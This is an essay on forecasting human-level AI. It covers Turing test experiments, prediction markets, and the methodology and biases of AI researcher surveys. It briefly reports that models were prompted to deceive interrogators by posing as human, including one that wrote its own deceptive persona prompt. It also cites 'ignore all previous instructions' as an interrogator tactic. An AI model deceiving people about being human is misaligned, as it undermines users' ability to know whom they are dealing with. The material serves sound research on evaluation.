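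The human participants can also undermine the test by failing to show that they are human. Another commenter in the thread had found it surprisingly hard to convince people that they were talking to a human. Someone who doesn't know how AI fails will make small talk instead of volunteering the kind of answer a machine would get wrong, which is why Metaculus wants experts on both sides.

Having a human there to compare with makes a difference too. In Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, each judge talked to a single partner, and judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. When researchers gave judges a human and an older language model side by side, the judges caught the model more than 90% of the time. (The prompts also differed, so the comparison isn't clean.)

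Every test in the table except the Metaculus test uses typed text. Speech gives judges more evidence. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right about 84% of those between a human and a machine but wrong about 30% of those between two humans. The errors suggest that some judges were quick to suspect a machine.

### The forecasts

In December 2024, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* was 60%, with 791 forecasters. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), which concerns the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, stood at 85% in September 2025. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60% chance, although the two questions describe practically the same event. As of October 2025, the median date for the long, informed, adversarial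 test was 10 May 2029, with a quarter of the probability before November 2026 and a quarter after October 2033.

A fourth forecast, from Manifold's *AGI When?*, looks very different. It is a market on when a machine will pass any high-quality adversarial test, and in May 2026 it showed an expected year of 2046. That is an average rather than a median, and traders treat the last year on the list as "this year or later". Even so, they must have thought a pass by 2030 quite unlikely, because putting 25% on a pass by 2030 and the rest on 2050 would have given an average of 2045. Yet one trader had earlier added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%.

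AI did not get worse at conversation in between. Traders commented that nobody seemed to be planning a test, and one argued that no company would train an AI to lie as thoroughly as passing would require. The price therefore probably reflects whether anyone will hold the test and build a system to enter it as much as what AI can do. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules do at least provide for a final session in 2029.

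### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The best evidence on the three-party version comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, by the UC San Diego cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025). It reports two preregistered experiments, one with 126 psychology undergraduates and the other with 158 paid workers from the research platform Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human "witness". The interrogator questioned a human and an AI on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 rounds, with a median of eight messages each.

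Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. The short one told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave some background, such as recent news and what the participants were being paid. The other, the persona prompt, also told the model to behave like a rather introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture and used slang. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They also entered ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention.

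In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added an experiment with 205 Prolific workers in which every game ran for a full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
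|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5, persona | | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators judge it to be the human at a rate not significantly below 50%. The rule is slightly awkward because a small sample makes it easier to pass. GPT-4.5 with the short prompt passed among Prolific workers with a rate of 42% in 76 games, but the same rate in four times as many games would have been a clear failure. The pass for GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't depend on a small sample, since interrogators chose it significantly more often than the real person.

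The model changed along with the time limit, so the drop from 76% to 59% may not be due only to the extra time. Llama is a fairer comparison because the persona and recruiting platform stayed the same, and it fell from 65% to 56%. ELIZA also fell. Chance could explain either drop, but it seems more likely that the extra ten minutes helped the judges somewhat.

### Longer games in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish, expecting the model to fail because Finnish text is scarce in training data and colloquial Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. To address an objection that researchers had written the persona in the American experiments, they had GPT-5.2 write its own prompt. It cast itself as a student or worker aged 18 to 35 who makes small slips, forgets details and sometimes dodges a question. GPT-5.2 seems to have worked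 out well enough what it takes to appear humanlike, although Bergen had suggested, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that models may be less able to work this out than to appear humanlike.

In 36 games, 17 judges ended up right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The model passed by the standard that Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance, but with so few games, the result is also compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but they were less like the strict tests than that length suggests, because everyone was judging and answering at once and the median judge asked only five questions. The model was also given the length of the human's answer and matched it.

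### Which rules these results meet

These results easily satisfy Turing's forecast, though about 25 years late. GPT-4.5 met it even without the persona, as interrogators chose it as the human 36% of the time overall with the short prompt. The forecast's threshold is so low that ELIZA came within three percentage points of it among Prolific workers.

The persona models have reached the success rate required for the Loebner silver medal, but nobody has shown that they could do so under the medal's conditions of 25 minutes of questioning by practised judges. Mollick was therefore generous to credit GPT-4.5 with that part of Metaculus's question. Neither experiment comes close to the conditions of the Kurzweil–Kapor rules or the long Metaculus test. Jones and Bergen list expert judges, rewards for accuracy and games of an hour or more as future work.

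Forecasters seem to have treated a five-minute pass as weak evidence about a two-hour test with experts. In February 2025, a month before the first five-minute results came out, the median Metaculus forecast for a pass on the long test was February 2029. Eight months later it was May 2029. The date should have moved earlier if forecasters had considered the five-minute pass strong evidence.

### From passing to human-level ability

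Kurzweil treats passing such a test as a sufficient milestone for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes the book's forecast that computers will pass by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". The argument has three premises: conversation can probe any ability a person has, expert judges will probe those abilities, and they will catch any system that lacks one. If all three are true, a system that passes has all of these abilities.

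Kapor accepts most of this, which is why he bet against the machine. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (Kapor 2002), he writes that the test covers anything in human experience, from art to personal history, and that a smart judge will ask about things a computer can't know. He argues that most of what people know about having a body and feelings is tacit, so nobody has written it down and a machine can't learn it from books.

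Conversation can show whether a machine can talk about folding a shirt, but not whether it can fold one. Researchers have therefore proposed an "embodied Turing test", which *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain* describes as a test of skill in the physical world. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, partly addressed this limitation by adding vision tasks such as estimating colours and detecting objects. The limitation is acceptable when forecasting AGI as LEAP defines it, because that definition leaves out physical work.

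The short length of these tests also limits what they can detect. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new memories, but a two-hour conversation would barely expose that weakness, since the whole transcript fits in the model's working memory. Coworkers would notice it on the second day, when the model had forgotten everything from the first.

The third limit is that a pass can show only the abilities a judge would expect of the person the machine pretends to be. A machine posing as a 19-year-old can answer a question about contract law by saying it doesn't know. Samotsvety's top-5% opponent with experts on call helps, because a machine facing that opponent can't claim ignorance as often. But HLMI requires machines to beat human workers at every task, which is a higher standard than any single human opponent sets.

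Ordinary judges mostly don't probe. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games made small talk in 61% of them and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The tactics associated with the most accurate verdicts, such as typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were rare. In Finland, judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in only 2, because the machine was usually the one writing colloquially.

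The strict tests have the advantage of using expert judges, which should repair this premise, but it isn't certain how much this would help. Jones and Bergen found that people who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, were no better at spotting one, though using a chatbot every day is not the same as studying how chatbots fail.

**Will a system without the ability be caught?** Kapor's own example is the best test of this, since a language model has no body, and the results are mixed. In a 2025 Turing test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, a model knew the facts and the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. But Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective. People have written a great deal about being in love and feeling the wind on their face, and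 a model can draw on that writing. In Finland, questions about the physical surroundings gave no advantage either. Kapor seems to have underestimated how much of the tacit knowledge had been written down, at least for experiences that everybody writes about.

Jones and Bergen reject the charge that models pass by using superficial tricks. They argue that a model must seem more human than half of the real people it faces, which style alone can't achieve. This argument is less convincing than it sounds, because interrogators preferred GPT-4.5 to real humans. It can't have been more human than actual people, so it matched the interrogators' expectations better. If those expectations are mostly about slang and missing commas, as they often were in Finland, style can do much to help a machine pass.

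### What a failure shows

A capable machine can also fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Steve Worswick, who built Mitsuku, observed that a bot that gives the exact population of Norway will seem less human than one that doesn't know it. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were among their most accurate when they based their verdict on the human witness not knowing something. As AI improves, it has more knowledge to hide. Hiding it also takes skill, but an employer doesn't need that skill in a machine that does accounting.

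Developers may also train their models to be honest about what they are. One of the Manifold traders thought this nearly guaranteed that Kurzweil would lose on the letter of the rules. The worry looks exaggerated for short games, since GPT-5.2 claimed to be human and put the instruction to do so in its own prompt. It is more serious for a two-hour test with experts, because a model would have to keep up the lie while they tried everything to expose it, and companies have little reason to train for that. Samotsvety conceded that judges might still identify an AI long after it had become highly capable and economically valuable.

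None of the definitions of human-level AI used by ESPAI or LEAP requires a machine to pass for a human. ESPAI even excludes work in which being human is itself an advantage. A forecaster who says that AGI can't arrive before the long test is passed is adding a constraint that these definitions don't support.

Deception still has some merit as a measure because a judge can change the subject at any moment or return to a weak answer, so developers can't prepare a machine for a fixed set of questions. To keep fooling an expert for two hours, a machine has to remember what it has said, reason about unfamiliar problems at a believable level and guess what the judge suspects. A pass under the Metaculus conditions would be strong evidence of broad ability in conversation, and probably of much else. Forecasters would learn very little from a failure unless they also knew what gave the machine away.

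### How long from the silver test to AGI?

Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) asks for the time between that milestone and an AGI system. In October 2025 the estimate was 1.3 years, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) showed it with a range of roughly 1.1 to 2.5 years. Only 41 people had made forecasts.

Such a short gap makes sense if silver is one of the last things AI will manage. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued in 2023 that fully automating AI research would bring silver-level ability after a brief burst of rapid progress. If AI could reach silver only by that route, the gap could be close to zero, or AGI could even come first, which doesn't fit the wording "years after" well. The persona experiments suggest that AI is unlikely to need that route, since GPT-4.5 was fooling people in five-minute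 games in early 2025, when AI was far from automating its own research.

If that result counted as silver, adding 1.3 years to March 2025 gives the summer of 2026. Brockman called GPT-6 Astra AGI that September, which would make the forecast look very accurate, but Marcus rejected the claim. If the result didn't count, because the games were too short and the judges too inexperienced, the 1.3 years may not have started. Whether the forecast looks accurate or untested therefore depends on how silver and AGI are defined, and neither definition has anything to do with how fast AI is improving.

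The 1.3 years also fits poorly with Metaculus's other forecasts. Later in 2026, the medians for the weakly general and general AI questions were a little over three years apart. The silver test is one of four parts of the easier question, so an AI must pass it by the time that question resolves and could do so well before. The gap counted from the silver test should therefore be the longer one. The mismatch may arise partly because the difference between two medians need not equal the median gap, or because the questions may define AGI differently. But because so few forecasters contributed to it, the 1.3 years deserves the least weight of these numbers.

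## Asking researchers to date each task

ESPAI has far more contributors, with thousands of AI researchers each spending about 15 minutes on a few questions. The survey team turns their answers into a date for each task. The team also asks directly about human-level AI, so anyone can check whether the researchers' dates for the tasks are consistent with their date for human-level AI.

### From invitation to date

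For the 2023 round, the team wrote to everyone it could find contact details for who had published the previous year at any of five AI conferences or in one journal, about 20,000 people. It described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", offered payment, typically $50, and sent many reminders. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% of those invited answered at least one question and 14% reached the end.

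Each respondent got four tasks to date, chosen at random from 32 in the earlier rounds and 39 in 2023. This gave about 250 answers per task.

An answer consists of three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Half the respondents see the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and fill in how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half see a set of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years from now, and fill in the probabilities. (For HLMI the last of these is 40 years, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).)

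The respondent gives only three points, so the team fits a curve to them to estimate the respondent's view of the years in between. The curve comes from the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times. The cumulative curve starts at zero today and rises towards 100%. It has only two parameters, shape and scale, so it usually passes close to the three points but not exactly through them.

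Suppose a researcher is asked when AI will be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home. She answers 10% within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 35. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 9 years fits her answer well. On this curve, the probability that the task is feasible within *t* years is

1 − (1 + *t*/9) × e^(−*t*/9)

This gives 10.7% at 5 years, 49.6% at 15 and 90.0% at 35. It also gives 26% at 9 years, a figure she did not give.

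The team then averages the curves. Suppose the only other respondents are an optimist, whose waiting times are all a fifth as long as hers, and a sceptic, whose waiting times are all four times as long.

| Researcher | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1 | 3 | 7 | Over 99% |
| First researcher | 5 | 15 | 35 | 50% |
| Sceptic | 20 | 60 | 140 | 7% |
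| Average of the three curves | 2 | 14 | 88 | 52% |

The bottom row is the average of the probabilities for each year. Averaging the three 50% dates instead would give 26 years, because the sceptic's 60 years would greatly increase the mean. Averaging probabilities limits the sceptic's effect on the figure for any year, since the lowest probability the sceptic can give is zero.

The average has a wide range, from 2 to 88 years. Some of that width comes from each researcher's own uncertainty, but much of it comes from disagreement between them. The published ESPAI ranges mix the two in the same way, so a wide range doesn't mean the typical respondent was that unsure.

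### The dates

| Round | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly moved in the first six years. *2022 ai expert survey results*, the team's preliminary report on the second round, gave the date as 2059, which became 2060 after the team cleaned the data again. The report described the forecast as about eight years shorter because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were just the time between the two surveys. The date then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

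People have long tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether the shift in researchers' dates between the 2022 and 2023 surveys reflects evidence or this habit. The 2023 date was 24 years away, which fits the habit, but the 2016 and 2022 dates don't fit it. If habit explains the shift, the respondents would have had to pick it up in the same year that chatbots became famous. Evidence seems the more likely explanation, although excitement about ChatGPT could have had the same effect.

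AI Impacts published the 2024 round, which had 1,580 respondents, in 2026. The report's title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates moved earlier again. The researchers answered before the AI-generated proofs of 2026, so even the newest round records what they thought two years ago.

Most of the 39 task dates in the 2023 round were within ten years. These are some of the nearest and all of the furthest:

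| Task | 50% chance by |
|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2028 or earlier |
| Write a song that passes for a popular musician's new one | 2028 or earlier |
| Download a language model and fine-tune it, unaided | 2028 or earlier |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2035 |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 2035 |
| Install the wiring in a new home | 2040 |
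| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2042 |
| Prove theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 |

(Grace and colleagues say that all but four tasks were within ten years, and then list the six exceptions shown here. The list is presumably right.)

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The two ways of asking should give the same result. A researcher who thinks there's a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years should put the chance within 20 years a bit above 50%. Because the team assigns the two versions at random, the two groups should hold similar beliefs on average.

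In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. This 17-year gap depends only on which way the question was asked. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which produces the published date of 2047.

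The effect also appeared in the previous round, for which AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives 29 years for respondents who filled in years and 46 for those who filled in probabilities.

| Respondents filled in | 2022 round | 2023 round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 29 years | 17 years | −12 |
| Probabilities | 46 years | 34 years | −12 |
| Difference | 17 years | 17 years | |

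Both groups shortened their wait by 12 years, so the difference between them was the same in both rounds. The exact match is partly luck, but it supports trusting the change in ESPAI forecasts from one round to the next more than their level. The level is unreliable because an arbitrary choice of wording can double it. The change is much more reliable as long as the wording stays the same, which is why the team has kept almost all of its questions identical.

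One possible cause is that the years printed on the form influence the answers. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may take them as the sensible range and spread her probability across it, while someone who has to fill in the years herself isn't given a range. This is a guess, and it wouldn't show which answer is closer to what people believe. Many respondents may have had no settled belief about the year before they were asked.

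### Every task and every occupation

The wording of the target has a much larger effect. In the 2023 round, the dates for HLMI and FAOL were 69 years apart, and in the earlier rounds they were also more than sixty years apart.

This is a logical problem because HLMI, read literally, is at least as hard to reach as FAOL. FAOL should therefore be at least about as likely as HLMI by any given year. But the respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance only by 2037, and the gap between the dates is much larger at higher probabilities.

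The team asked 1,714 people the HLMI question and a different 774 the FAOL question, so the answers could differ without any respondent contradicting themselves. But the team chose the members of each group at random, so the two groups should have had similar views about AI. If both had understood their question as written, their dates would have been close together.

Grace and colleagues say that they don't know the cause, and offer several candidates.

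Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL group may have allowed for wars and bans, but this can't explain much of the difference between the forecasts. The HLMI forecast was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so it was probably around 30% by 2037, compared with 10% for FAOL. For disruption to explain the whole difference, the FAOL group would have had to believe there was about a two-in-three chance that something would derail AI research within 14 years.

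The FAOL group first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then tried to name one of the last occupations to be automated. They therefore had a specific, hard-to-automate job in mind when they reached the FAOL question. The HLMI group wasn't asked these questions first and may have pictured a generally brilliant machine without searching for the task that would be hardest to automate.

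Some respondents may picture physical work only when a question mentions "occupations". Some may also answer the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) as if it asked when employers would *adopt* the machines, although the question's wording rules this out. Grace and colleagues suspect both because of test sessions in which people thought aloud as they answered.

The second and third explanations both seem plausible, and both could easily be true. A smaller survey gives some support to the second. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, in *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020), asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could do. The median answers gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50, so these researchers expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. A respondent who reads "every task"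 as "nearly every task" will give a date decades earlier than someone who has just been made to think about the last task.

If that's right, the FAOL date is more carefully considered, because those respondents had at least looked for the hard cases. But it's also less stable. It moved more than twenty years later between 2016 and 2022, despite rapid progress in AI, then 48 years earlier in a single year, and nothing that happened in AI would justify both changes.

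Other ESPAI answers have similar problems. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the respondents' 10% chance that AI will be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. He argues that if a machine with a completely different design can do everything better than a person, it won't be only slightly better, so there should be no wait between HLMI and vastly better AI. This is a little too strong, since a machine could be far ahead at most tasks and barely ahead at its worst one, but 10% is still strangely low. Muehlhauser expected AI to be vastly superhuman at many jobs before it reached human level at the last remaining one.

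### The hardest tasks against all tasks

The task dates provide another check on the HLMI forecast. Every task that people do is a necessary milestone for HLMI, so HLMI can't be more likely by any given date than the least likely of those tasks.

The respondents put solving a long-standing mathematical problem at 2050, three years after HLMI. That isn't quite a contradiction, because a machine could outdo human mathematicians at their ordinary work without solving a problem that has defeated all of them. But mathematicians regularly prove theorems for the top journals, and the respondents put that task at 2045, only two years before HLMI.

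A two-year margin is suspiciously small. It gives the theorem task a little over a 50% chance of being achieved by 2047, and HLMI a 50% chance. So in nearly every future in which machines could prove those theorems by 2047, they could also wire houses, perform surgery and do everything else that people do. Someone who thought that theorem-proving would come last might accept this, but it looks wrong now that AI has helped to prove new theorems while some robots still take minutes to fold a garment.

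The FAOL date has the opposite problem, coming 66 years after the last of the 39 tasks. The FAOL group may have been thinking of something that isn't on the list, such as a job that depends on trust or very fine handiwork. Yet their most common category of suggestions for the last occupation was computer and mathematical work, and respondents expected AI to manage the hardest mathematical task by 2050. It's unclear what work they thought would remain for mathematicians for the rest of the century.

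Respondents don't seem to base their dates for human-level AI on their dates for individual tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 repeated tasks came forward by one year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 moving later. Over the same period, the date for high-level machine intelligence came forward by 13 years and the date for full automation of labor by 48. The difference is partly one of scale, since a task that is eight years off can't come forward by 13. But if respondents were working from the task dates, the 11 tasks that moved later should have reduced the shift in the overall dates somewhat.

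In *Forecasting AI progress* (2022), Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported on a 2019 survey that included some of the people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. In 2019 these respondents expected several near-term milestones sooner than they had before, but their date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The HLMI change wasn't statistically significant because the group was small. Researchers contacted for the first time in 2019 gave 2060 for a similar definition, close to the dates from the first two ESPAI rounds.

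This fits Muehlhauser's suspicion that people's overall dates never depended on the individual tasks. Forecasters who want to use milestones would do best to treat the ESPAI task dates and the HLMI date as two separate sets of opinions, and they can't cite the task dates as the reasoning behind the HLMI date.

Using fewer milestones and asking people to put them in order might help. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel did this in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference for specialists in artificial general intelligence. The four milestones were passing the Turing test, doing the work of a third-grade schoolchild, doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize, and going beyond human level. Most respondents expected human-level AI within decades, but they disagreed strongly about the dates and the order.

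The disagreement about order matters more. If the specialists had all agreed that the school milestone would come before the Nobel one, they would all have seen an AI that managed primary school as an early sign. Without an agreed order, one specialist would take the same event to mean that human-level AI is near, while another would learn almost nothing from it. It's also unclear how each specialist pictured the Turing test, which belongs at the start of the list if it means a five-minute chat with a stranger but near the end if it means two hours with an expert.

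### Changing the calculation

The published dates also depend on how the survey team analysed the answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data with four changes to the method.

The first replaced the gamma curve with a flexible one that passes exactly through all three of a respondent's points. This changed the overall results only slightly, which is reassuring.

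Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so it can't represent a researcher who thinks there's a 20% chance that the event will never happen. The choice of curve also matters most beyond the last point a respondent gave. FAOL's date of 2116 was 93 years away, and respondents who filled in probabilities usually weren't asked about anything more than 50 years ahead. For them, the curve around 2116 is extrapolation, whichever family of curves the analyst picks.

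Adamczewski's second change was to take the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. For the three invented researchers, the median for each year is the first researcher's probability, because hers is always the middle value.

| Method | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 2 | 14 | 88 |
| Median of the probabilities | 5 | 15 | 35 |

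Using the median instead of the mean hardly changes the 50% date in this example, but it shrinks the range from 86 years to 30 because it leaves out the optimist's early years and the sceptic's late ones. So a headline such as "a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027" may depend heavily on a minority who expected HLMI very soon.

Adamczewski was unsure which method is better and regarded the mean as reasonable too. The median conveniently gives the same result whether it is applied to probabilities or to dates. In the example, it gives 15 years either way, whereas the mean gives 14 years one way and 26 the other. The mean has some advantage, though, for planning against an early arrival. If a tenth of researchers are nearly sure that HLMI is close, a planner would want to know, and the median may not reflect their view at all.

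The third change combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast. Adamczewski found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, so the public mostly hears the earlier of two answers to arguably the same question. Averaging the two curves would put the 50% date between 2047 and 2116.

Pooling the two groups' answers makes sense if they differ only because of the questions' wording, since they are then two noisy measurements of the same opinion. But if the FAOL group was really answering a question about robots or adoption, the pooled date describes no definite event. Nobody knows which explanation is right, so anyone who quotes 2047 should at least quote 2116 as well.

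The published graph shows a random selection of individual curves around the average. Adamczewski's last change was to shade the region that contains the middle half of respondents instead, so that readers could see how far apart respondents were. The respondents themselves seem not to know how much they disagree. When the survey team asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

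### Who answers

About 85% of the people invited to take the 2023 survey didn't reply. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant thought the resulting selection bias was serious enough to question whether the survey was worth its cost.

The response rate isn't unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, though the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. The results could still be biased if the people who replied expect different things from those who didn't.

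The team could check for response bias on a few characteristics. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average person invited, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who did their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for that would make the overall date earlier, but only by about a year even if half of those invited had studied in Asia.

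Opinions are harder to check than demographics. AI Impacts argues that people worried about AI can't be driving its results, because only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave the same median risk of human extinction as the rest. This is a good defence of the extinction figures, but a weaker one of the dates. An invitation to a survey on "the future of AI progress" mentions progress but not risk, so researchers who find AI progress exciting might be more likely to reply, and they might also expect more of it.

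Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee found that this kind of selection can affect forecasts. One of their three conferences was devoted to human-level AI, and the people there gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two general conferences. ESPAI's broad invitation list is therefore an advantage over Baum and colleagues' survey, whose 21 respondents had all chosen to attend a conference on building general intelligence.

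The best argument for using the survey anyway comes from a reply in the forum discussion, which says that non-response biases comparisons between questions less than it biases the answers themselves. If enthusiasts are overrepresented, they will probably make every date earlier, but the order of the tasks may stay the same, and that order is a large part of what milestone forecasters want to know. The same reasoning applies to changes between rounds, provided that the same kinds of people keep replying. The 2023 round invited authors from six venues, up from two in 2022, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to the answers.

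### Whether researchers can forecast

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, which is different from being experts in forecasting it. A person can be very good at training neural networks and have no practice at estimating probabilities. The median respondent had also worked in their area of AI for only five years, so most had not had long to see whether predictions came true.

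The respondents' dates for HLMI range from a few years away to far beyond this century. At most one date can be right, so the typical researcher must be far off. AI Impacts also accepts this, but adds that the average of many poor guesses can still be good. That is true when some guesses are too early and others too late, but averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If all the respondents underestimated how quickly companies would increase spending on AI, for example, surveying 2,778 of them instead of 50 would not correct the error.

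There is some evidence that forecasters err in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters but still underestimated the progress.

The survey also gives respondents no chance to learn from one another. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, often over several rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 Delphi studies of AI published between 2014 and 2024. A respondent who dated FAOL seventy years after HLMI might change one of the dates if another participant asked which job would be left to automate. But repeated rounds take time and participants drop out, so the method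 is hard to use with thousands of people who are each paid $50. ESPAI's respondents answer once and aren't asked what obstacles they think remain.

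## Listing the obstacles and estimating a time for each

Nobody can tell which obstacles ESPAI's HLMI date of 2047 allows for. A forecaster can instead list the obstacles, estimate how long each will take to overcome, and get a date from those estimates. Many people have listed obstacles, but very few have estimated a time for each one.

### Lists of obstacles

In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 researchers about the limits of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Most worked on AI, and the rest included philosophers, neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists. Together, the researchers named 40 limitations that might stop deep learning from reaching human-level AI, which Cremer defined as doing about as well as an average adult on tests of the mental abilities that paid work requires.

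Cremer deliberately didn't ask experts for dates, because a date doesn't show the reasons behind it. Their reasons differed widely. Given a limitation such as poor grammar, pessimists concluded that some essential insight was missing, while optimists thought that deep learning would overcome the limitation anyway, or that intelligence didn't require overcoming it. So the experts disagreed about which obstacles belonged on the list as well as about how long each would take.

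AI has since overcome several of those limitations. Cremer asked why AI couldn't yet write the discussion section of a scientific paper, which it can now do. Grammar is no longer a problem, and GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing on Hendrycks and colleagues' profile. But the pessimists also complained that deep learning needed a disproportionate amount of extra data for each new ability, and people still list data efficiency as an obstacle.

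*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a sceptical forum post from November 2025, lists six obstacles, including hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, generalization and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. The claim is hard to believe for planning, since an AI agent that finishes a day-long software task has to break the job into parts and keep track of them. The post gives no time estimates, on the grounds that progress in basic science is hard to predict.

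Hierarchical planning was also on the list of the imaginary forecaster Muehlhauser described in 2016. An obstacle with such a broad name can stay on lists indefinitely, because nobody has said what would justify removing it.

A list also doesn't show which obstacles depend on others. In 2021 Cremer and Jess Whittlestone suggested that experts draw a map, with an arrow from each advance to the ones it would make possible. An advance with many arrows leading out of it would be an early warning, since several others could follow it quickly. If three obstacles all depend on the same advance, they may be overcome soon after it, and a forecaster who allows five years for each in turn would then predict a date that is much too late.

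In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists which factors could enable or block AGI by 2040. The typical expert on the panel must think something will probably block it, because the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Together, these put the chance of AGI by 2039 at roughly 20%.

### Judging the size of each obstacle

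In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) started from the areas where GPT-5 lost points on the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Khoja. They sorted the obstacles by the size of the advance needed to overcome each. "Business as usual" means ordinary research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is an advance like the first reasoning models of 2024, and a "paradigm shift" is one on the scale of the pretrained transformer, the design behind today's language models.

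| Obstacle | Their evidence in October 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about space | GPT-4o scored 44% on part of a benchmark and GPT-5 scored 71%; people average 89% | Business as usual |
| Knowing how the physical world behaves | The best models barely beat chance at judging whether a video is physically plausible | Business as usual |
| Solving puzzles from pictures | Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the same puzzles came as text | Business as usual |
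| Spatial working memory | GPT-4o scored 39% and GPT-5 60%, still below the human average | Business as usual |
| Hearing | A start-up's voice models beat those of the largest AI companies | Business as usual |
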